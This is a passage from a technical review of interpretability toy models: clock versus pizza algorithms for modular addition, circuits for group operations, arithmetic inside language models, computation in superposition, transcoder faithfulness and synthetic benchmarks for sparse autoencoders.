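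The network with ordinary attention ran the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The network with constant attention ran a different algorithm, the pizza, which computes the answer from the average of the two vectors.

For 10 + 5 modulo 12, the midpoint of the two vectors is (−0.183, −0.183), which lies at 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, again the position of 3. For 8 + 7, which also equals 3, the midpoint lies in the same direction but almost four times as far from the centre. In general, the midpoints for a given answer all lie on one line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

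The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The cost is that the score now depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about the answer. On a 12-step circle, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have the same midpoint but different answers. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another.

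These differences give a researcher measurements that can tell the two apart:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to $a$'s vector and to $b$'s | 33% | 99% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on $a-b$ (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

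The first measurement works because the pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

A good fit to a formula is a much weaker test. When the team isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it was the wrong algorithm. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

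#### What moves a network between them

To find out where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary attention matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Among networks with circular embeddings, the pizza dominated at low $\alpha$ and the clock at high $\alpha$, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. The team attributes this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight is still a single number.

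Many networks ran neither algorithm cleanly. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves instead. The test for circularity was strict: the four main components of the embedding had to match pure waves almost perfectly, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail. Even so, finding the clock algorithm in one network is poor evidence that another network uses it.

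### One algorithm or two?

Later work by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which is related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders can identify it. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

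A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead picks out a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. The right answer is in the group for every frequency, and few wrong answers are. If so, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this growth in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs with trainable embeddings.

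In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that constant and trainable attention lead to the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations.

This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues, unless "algorithm" means something fairly abstract. The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle. A researcher can treat the two as one mechanism when studying whether networks combine evidence from several circles, but not when studying whether attention multiplies its inputs.

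Some networks other than transformers use periodic features too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on modular addition with pictures as inputs also combined these features using trigonometric identities.

### Rearranging five objects

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, in which the network combines two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and their order can affect the result. Combining them is a group operation, and modular addition is a simpler example of one.

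Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network generalises the clock. It represents each rearrangement $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's score.

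The evidence was similar to that for the clock. Two of the predicted patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the MLP's activations that matched the main product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except where the matrix is a single number (1 or −1). Almost every neuron took only a few values, each shared by a set of related rearrangements called a coset. For example, a neuron might test whether the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular position. The two inputs each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and these add up to zero whenever the object ends up there. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

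They argued that the evidence of Chughtai and colleagues either fitted this account equally well or couldn't be replicated. They also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would do no harm, because the neurons only need to detect whether the two contributions cancel. The replacement lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

#### A stricter test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, which explains both why the neurons fit the matrix patterns and why their values are constant on cosets.

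It also explained why, in the earlier results, networks learned one pattern much more often than another with matrices of the same size. A full circuit for the common pattern needs at least 25 neurons, and one for the rare pattern needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, checks the idealised network's accuracy, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the explanation is good, this takes less time than trying every input. Of the 100 networks they trained, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee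 for any network, although the team accepts that its translation of that explanation may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation can't be right, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence that an explanation was right, though failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

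*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits this line of work with unifying the two accounts. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but about half of the trained networks remain unexplained.

### Seeds and sweeps

Networks that learn the same algorithm still differ in the details. Nanda and colleagues examined four more seeds, and all four used the clock, with three or four key frequencies each. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on rearrangements and found that the networks varied in which patterns they learned, how many, and in what order. Their results supported only what they call *weak universality*, in which networks learn different circuits that follow common principles, and not *strong universality*, in which networks learn the same circuits.

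Training length also affects ablation results. In the modular addition networks of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, continued weight decay added rotations until the networks used nearly all 26 that a modulus of 53 allows. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number a researcher had to remove to destroy performance rose sharply. The same small ablation could therefore break a network soon after grokking but have little effect later.

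Explaining one network well shows that an algorithm is possible, but not whether it is typical. A researcher with a toy model should therefore train several seeds at each setting and vary at least the width, depth and attention. She should classify every network by measurements chosen in advance and report what share ran each algorithm and what share fit none.

The sweep also helps when choosing which toy network to compare with a language model. Language models have ordinary attention, which favours the clock, but they are also very wide, which favours the pizza, so the toy results alone don't settle which algorithm to expect.

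### How language models add

Ordinary sums don't wrap round, but their last digit does, because it is the sum modulo 10. A language model could therefore reuse the toy mechanism for the last digit, but it would need something else to estimate the size of the sum.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this kind of division of labour. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they studied GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition, and GPT-J and Phi-2 given examples in the prompt. All three models represented numbers with waves of a few frequencies. The MLPs mainly used low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used high frequencies for modular arithmetic. The toy transformer had no such division, because its task didn't require estimating the answer's size.

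*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the representation of numbers as a helix. Position along the helix corresponds to a number's size, and the angle around it corresponds to a remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model uses a version of the clock algorithm to combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. Their interventions showed that the helix plays a causal role in addition.

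Two other accounts explain arithmetic in language models without mentioning trigonometry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama-3-8B, they found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raise the probability of matching answers. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the model's accuracy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95.

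These accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 implements a heuristic, and its response is also periodic, with period 10. Anthropic's two paths correspond fairly well to the low and high frequencies that Zhou and colleagues describe. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading, because it found a sparse set of addition neurons in a Llama model and grouped them by the period of their responses. The accounts still differ on whether the model computes sums of angles or has learned many separate patterns that happen to be periodic.

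Models can also combine the effects of several attention heads to compute an arithmetic function. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B examples in which every sum was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, the model followed the new rule 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt of normal sums, the model went back to ordinary addition every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. No single head performed the whole +1 step. One head raised the probability of the next number up, another raised that of all larger digits, and others lowered that of the original answer or the number below it. This looks more like a collection of heuristics than a rotation, but it only describes how the model adds the extra one, not how it computes the original sum.

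#### Which parts of the toy model carry over

*Arithmetic in the Wild* confirmed the circular representation. The paper trained probes on ordinary addition to find waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, then changed these waves inside the model to encode a different number. The output changed to match. The same intervention also worked on cyclic tasks, such as calculating with months, although the probes had not been trained on them.

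The cyclic tasks also show a limit of the toy model. Counting months is addition modulo 12, and the Llama model represents the months in a circle. But it appears to do the calculation with the base-10 waves it uses for ordinary sums, rather than with a 12-step circle. It apparently uses a more general adding mechanism than a network trained on this task alone would learn.

The full algorithm is only partly confirmed in language models. Like the toy model, they combine periodic representations of two numbers into one for the sum, but they also need a separate estimate of size. It is less clear whether they combine the representations by multiplying sines and cosines. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns that models can have similar representations of numbers but use them in fundamentally different ways.

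In the same paper, when networks learned addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determined whether waves appeared. If numbers took up several tokens, the network had to compute each part of the answer modulo 1,000, and it learned circles. If each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the optimiser affected which representation the network learned. A toy model of addition should therefore split numbers the same way as the language model it represents.

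The toy work also suggests a way to test whether a language model uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. On a circle with period 10, numbers whose last digits differ by 5 are exactly opposite. A researcher could remove the waves with other periods and measure the model's confidence when it adds such pairs. If confidence fell much more for these pairs than for others, the model would probably be averaging the two numbers' positions, as in the pizza algorithm. If confidence stayed the same, the clock would be the better explanation.

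## Recognising a toy model that does something else

The networks that learned the pizza algorithm instead of the clock algorithm still learned to add. A toy model can fail more completely: it can reach a promising loss without the mechanism it was built to contain. Researchers can often detect this before looking at any language model. The best-documented case is a small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

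### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Storing features in superposition only requires that they can be recovered, but computing in superposition requires a layer to evaluate more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. This may be possible if few inputs are active at once.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, thought that networks trained on realistic tasks may often do something like this, and built a toy model of it. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and the target for each is

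$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

A fixed random matrix $W_E$ turns the inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes this vector as input and adds its output to the vector, and $W_E^{\top}$ converts the sum back into 100 outputs. The $x_i$ part of the target can pass straight through the residual connection, which seems to leave the neurons with 100 ReLU functions to compute.

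The naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

Half the functions have this error and half have none, so the average error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike. It looked as if the neurons were computing the functions jointly.

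Braun and colleagues were careful to call the effect "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They also said they chose a width of 1,000 because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width. They wanted a test case for a tool that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the same network to test a later tool.

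### An unintended term in the targets

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons had a different task from the one intended. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly. The residual connection therefore outputs a slightly scrambled copy of the input:

$$W_E^{\top}W_E\,x = (I-M)\,x$$

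where $M$ contains the small overlaps between directions, with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply the difference:

$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - (I-M)x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

Suppose the directions for inputs 3 and 8 have a dot product of 0.03. When only input 8 is active, with the value 1, the residual connection adds 0.03 to output 3, which should be zero. The neurons then lower the loss if they add −0.03 to that output.

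This extra work makes the task easier, probably because it lets the network share neurons with less error. When two inputs share a neuron, activity in one leaks into the output for the other. That leak is always an error when the targets are clean, but the mixing term makes some leaks part of the targets. The trained weights fit this explanation. The connection strength from each input to each output correlated strongly with the corresponding entry of $M$, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along 50 of the 100 directions that $M$ singles out.

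Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with an equivalent one that has no residual connection and learns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$ directly. They could then change $M$ without changing anything else.

| Mixing term in the targets | Loss on sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| Taken from the random embedding | Better than naive |
| Random numbers of similar size | Better than naive, with a similar pattern |
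| None | No better than naive |
| Present in training, then removed for fine-tuning | Returns to the naive level or worse at once |
| Increased gradually from zero | Falls steadily, is lowest near a scale of 0.03, then rises |

The fine-tuning experiment matters most because it tests Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. If so, a network that had already found the solution should have kept its advantage when switched to clean targets. According to the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the loss jumped as soon as the targets changed.

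Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars. The naive loss of 0.083 is strictly correct only for clean targets. Nobody has fully explained the trained network either. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone beat the naive solution but didn't match the trained loss. There is good evidence that the advantage needs the mixing term, but how the network uses it is less clear.

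### Changing the loss

The controls show that this network didn't compute in superposition, but they don't rule out that such a network could. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original toy model's creators, suggested changing the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) followed up on this suggestion in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier papers.

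They removed the residual connection, kept the 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of its square. With two outputs, for example, one solution might get the first exactly right and miss the second by 1, while another misses both by 0.8. The first solution has the lower average squared error, but the second has the lower average fourth power.

| | Errors 0 and 1 | Errors 0.8 and 0.8 |
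|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1.28 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1 | 0.82 |

With two functions, squared error favours ignoring one, while the fourth power favours doing both imperfectly. Consistent with this, the networks trained with squared error learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. The networks trained with higher exponents, tested from 2.5 to 8, all spread the error almost evenly over the 100 functions.

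The team then worked out how the network shares its neurons. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called a codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Codewords overlap little, so the output weights can usually identify the active input. To test this, the team moved the activations that one input produces onto the neurons of another input's codeword. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second input. A network with the same codewords but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the naive solution had about 28 times the trained network's loss.

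The factor of 28 partly reflects the choice of loss, since a fourth-power loss heavily penalises ignored functions. The swap is better evidence because it tests the proposed code directly. The word "compute" may also hide a compromise in which the network responds to an active input only about 81% as strongly as it should, to reduce leakage into the outputs that should be zero.

This is a convincing toy model of computation in superposition, but producing it required an unusual loss. Language models are not trained on squared or fourth-power errors, and none of these experiments tested whether full-scale models use such codes.

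### Tasks with a known limit

With the ReLU task, researchers had little to compare the trained network with except the naive solution. Another approach is to start from a task where theory shows what a small network can do.

The standard example is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, where each input is 0 or 1 and few are 1 at once. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, developed it from work first posted on the Alignment Forum. In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset $S$ of the inputs and computes

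$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on. Suppose one neuron connects to inputs 3, 17, 42 and 80. It outputs 1 when 3 and 17 are on, but also when 42 and 80 are on. To read the AND of 3 and 17, one averages over all the neurons connected to both. If 42 and 80 are on instead, only the few of those neurons that also connect to 42 and 80 respond, and the average stays near zero.

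For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs $d$. Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 d)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is fewer than the roughly 500 billion pairs of inputs, but the formula leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give a practical estimate of the width.

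Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. For tasks that include pairwise logic, computing $m'$ outputs takes at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. Storing $m'$ features can take as few as about $\log m'$. With a million features, and ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 3,700 neurons for computing compared with 14 for storing. Evidence that a model stores a million features therefore doesn't show that one layer can compute a million new ones.

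The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any task in a large family, depending on its weights. A network built for one particular task may need fewer neurons, as the construction for all pairs does. The definition of success matters too. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a vector must be for one layer to read every pairwise AND from it. When $k$ of $m$ features are active and $k$ is very small compared with $m$, the answer ranges from about $2k\log m$ to $16k\log m$, depending on where the output threshold lies and on whether all outputs must only be right almost always or the average number of errors must also vanish.

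A theorem of this kind shows that a solution exists, but not that training will find it. *Computation in Superposition* compares a hand-built network for recognising valid pairs of first names and surnames with a trained one, and reports that the trained network only partly uses the hand-built mechanism. A probe that reads the right answer from a network's activations may also be detecting something that training didn't put there, because Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks already make every pairwise AND readable.

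### A simple description that fails on new inputs

The same mistake can occur when a researcher simplifies an existing network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The first layer apparently computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second uses the depth to find the latest unmatched opening bracket.

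The team simplified its description of the second layer by keeping only the strongest directions in the layer's queries and keys, a common step in interpretability work. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. A researcher who trusted the four-dimensional description would have predicted errors that the original network didn't make.

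Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by making the model more accurate than the original. Transformers trained on this task give almost all of their final-layer attention to a single bracket, so the simplified model attended only to the highest-scoring one. It matched the original on new arrangements, but did better on nesting deeper than in training, where the original got about 75% right. So matching the original on one kind of new data doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

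The four-dimensional version probably failed because the strongest directions capture coarse properties, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These properties are enough for easy cases, but harder cases depend on finer distinctions, which account for little of the variation in the activations.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head reduced agreement with the original model on such names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. These models are small and the team simplified one part at a time, so the size of the problem in language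 models is unknown.

### When the small network has an easier way

Off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt's examples is one too high, shows how easily a toy task could reward the wrong mechanism. Ye and colleagues propose that Gemma-2 9B first computes the ordinary sum. In their account, at each example's answer, some heads that attend to the previous token record that the answer differs from the expected one, and later heads carry this difference to the final sum. This resembles an induction circuit that copies an operation instead of a token.

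A small network trained only on off-by-one sums could learn $a+b+1$ as a fixed rule, without using the examples in the prompt. To make the examples necessary, a researcher would have to vary the amount added from prompt to prompt and include ordinary addition.

She should also score different kinds of problem separately. Ye and colleagues did this when they asked Gemma-2 to infer base-8 addition from examples. 25 + 16 is 43 in base 8 and 41 in base 10, but 60 + 16 is 76 in both. The model was right on 93% of the problems where the two bases give the same answer, and on only 14 to 16% of the rest. An overall score would have depended mainly on how many problems of each kind the test contained.

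A toy model can fail to learn the behaviour for many reasons. With clean targets and squared error, the 50-neuron network never learned to share its neurons, but raising the exponent was enough to make it do so. A failure to learn is therefore evidence against one combination of network, data and training settings. It is only weak evidence about whether the mechanism is possible or whether a language model uses it.

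### Checks to make inside the toy model

- **Remove whatever is supposed not to matter.** Setting the mixing term to zero eliminated the original network's advantage. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put the random embedding back without the residual connection, their network learned the same kind of code as before.
- **Compare with the best simple solution, not just the first one.** With many inputs active at once, the networks of Bhagat and colleagues beat the naive solution even on clean targets. But a hand-built network that added a constant to the ignored outputs did about as well or better.
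- **Test outside the training distribution.** Braun and colleagues tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Testing across a range of sparsities revealed two different solutions, one for sparse inputs and one for dense inputs. For the bracket networks, new arrangements and deeper nesting exposed different errors.
- **Vary seeds and sizes, and repeat the test of the mechanism each time.** Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used ten seeds, and the evenness of the errors hardly changed. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* also reports even errors in a network about ten times larger, but the team didn't check whether that network uses codewords.

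## Building models with a known answer to test interpretability tools

A researcher can test an interpretability tool by running it on a model where she already knows what the tool should find. The model must contain whatever makes language models hard for the tool, such as overlapping features, but it doesn't have to imitate a particular circuit in a language model. Researchers write the computation by hand, generate activations from features they have chosen, or train a known behaviour into a real language model.

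### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes only what the activations contain, a transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes. It can therefore be wrong about the mechanism even when it gives the right output.

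Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example at Anthropic. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The inputs are either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer recovered the two neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature just for it:

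$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. When the input is $p$, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the feature correctly outputs $p$. When only the first input is 1, the feature stays off. Training favours this feature because it handles $p$ with one active feature instead of the three that the original mechanism needs. Olah found that the feature's appearance depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

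The two mechanisms agree at $p$, but they respond differently to small changes around it. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the Jacobians of the layer and of the memorising feature are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorising}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

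Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's depends on all three inputs. When Olah penalised the difference between the Jacobians during training, the memorising feature disappeared, but some remaining features were slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a language model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds small side effects that aren't worth modelling.

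*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made the same comparison for six published transcoders of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians had a cosine similarity to the real Jacobians that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. Real transcoders therefore misrepresent how outputs depend on inputs, but this measurement doesn't show that memorised data are the reason.

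### A transcoder that skips a step

Features often persist through many layers, and an ordinary transcoder has to learn them again at each one. To avoid this, Anthropic proposed cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that writing to later layers can hide intermediate steps.

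The toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. Four first-layer neurons, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, each detect one way a pair can differ. One second-layer neuron sums their outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever using a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, whereas removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps.

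The shortcut comes from the training objective. In a common version, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of its concatenated output vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have a total penalty of 4. A lookup table for only 16 inputs also has an unusually low penalty, so the toy model may exaggerate the problem.

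The team then looked for the same pattern in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. When Gemma 2 2B completed a memorised software licence with the word "sell", ordinary transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs working alongside some memorisation, while the cross-layer transcoder showed almost pure lookup. The verb features also responded to other lists of verbs, and steering them changed the verb forms the model produced in a made-up licence.

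The prediction is partly confirmed. Gemma shows the signs of skipped steps, but nobody knows its true circuit, and the lookup account could be right in this case.

### Compiled programs and trained circuits

Writing weights by hand is slow, so *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates it with a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, into transformer weights. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the sequence x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. A tool for finding circuits should find both of these parts.

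Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, with mostly zero weights and a separate set of dimensions for each variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version had a separate slot for each position. After compression, they could no longer be certain that the original program described how the network worked.

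In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, nearly all based on compiled programs, to get more natural weights while holding the circuit fixed. During training, they swapped one part's activations for those from another input and penalised the network if its output differed from what the program would give after the same swap. A second penalty applied if swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output. Without this penalty, parts outside the circuit also influenced the output.

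They used 16 of these networks to compare five tools for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand couldn't separate the two. But the networks had very small gradients, possibly because the team trained them until they passed every swap test. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, so its poor result may partly reflect how the team made the networks. (Another gradient-based tool, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC.)

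### Synthetic features for sparse autoencoders

A researcher can test a sparse autoencoder without a network to interpret. She chooses feature directions, decides which features are on in each sample, adds up their vectors and checks whether the autoencoder recovers the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, some tended to occur together, and many formed hierarchies, in the way that "golden retriever" belongs under "dog".

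Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each autoencoder entry detected its closest feature, using F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, while probes trained with the right labels averaged 0.974. Every feature here is a single direction, so the gap can't come from features that aren't, a common excuse for poor results on language models. However, the autoencoders had only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, which they consider realistic.

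Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the features. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before picking the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features badly. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions improved these autoencoders' reconstruction but worsened their recovery of the features. The autoencoders were apparently using the overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

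The choice of synthetic data can even reverse a ranking of autoencoders. The best ones on this benchmark were of the Matryoshka type, in which the first part of the feature list must reconstruct the activations on its own. That suits hierarchies, because general features can come first. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 0.03%, or about one feature. A researcher who ran only the simpler test would have discarded the Matryoshka type, though the two tests also used different scoring rules.

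#### Testing the scores themselves

Known features can also show whether a benchmark for real language models measures what it should. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of scores for sparse autoencoders. One score measures whether removing features corrects a biased classifier. Chanin calculated it for 35 trained autoencoders and for a perfect one built from the true features. According to Shi and colleagues, the perfect one ranked below 11 of the trained ones.

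Random variation is also a problem. Another score averaged 0.094 at one setting, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders with three training seeds each, only 7 of 34 measurements could reliably distinguish them. Chanin recommends dropping two of the scores. The most reliable score uses probes on 113 datasets.

Board games are a compromise between synthetic data and language, because the board is known but the model learns its own way to represent it. Shi and colleagues report results for autoencoders for a transformer trained on chess transcripts. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the autoencoders still scored 0.52 for reconstructing it. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which anyone could guess without looking at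 the game.

### Model organisms

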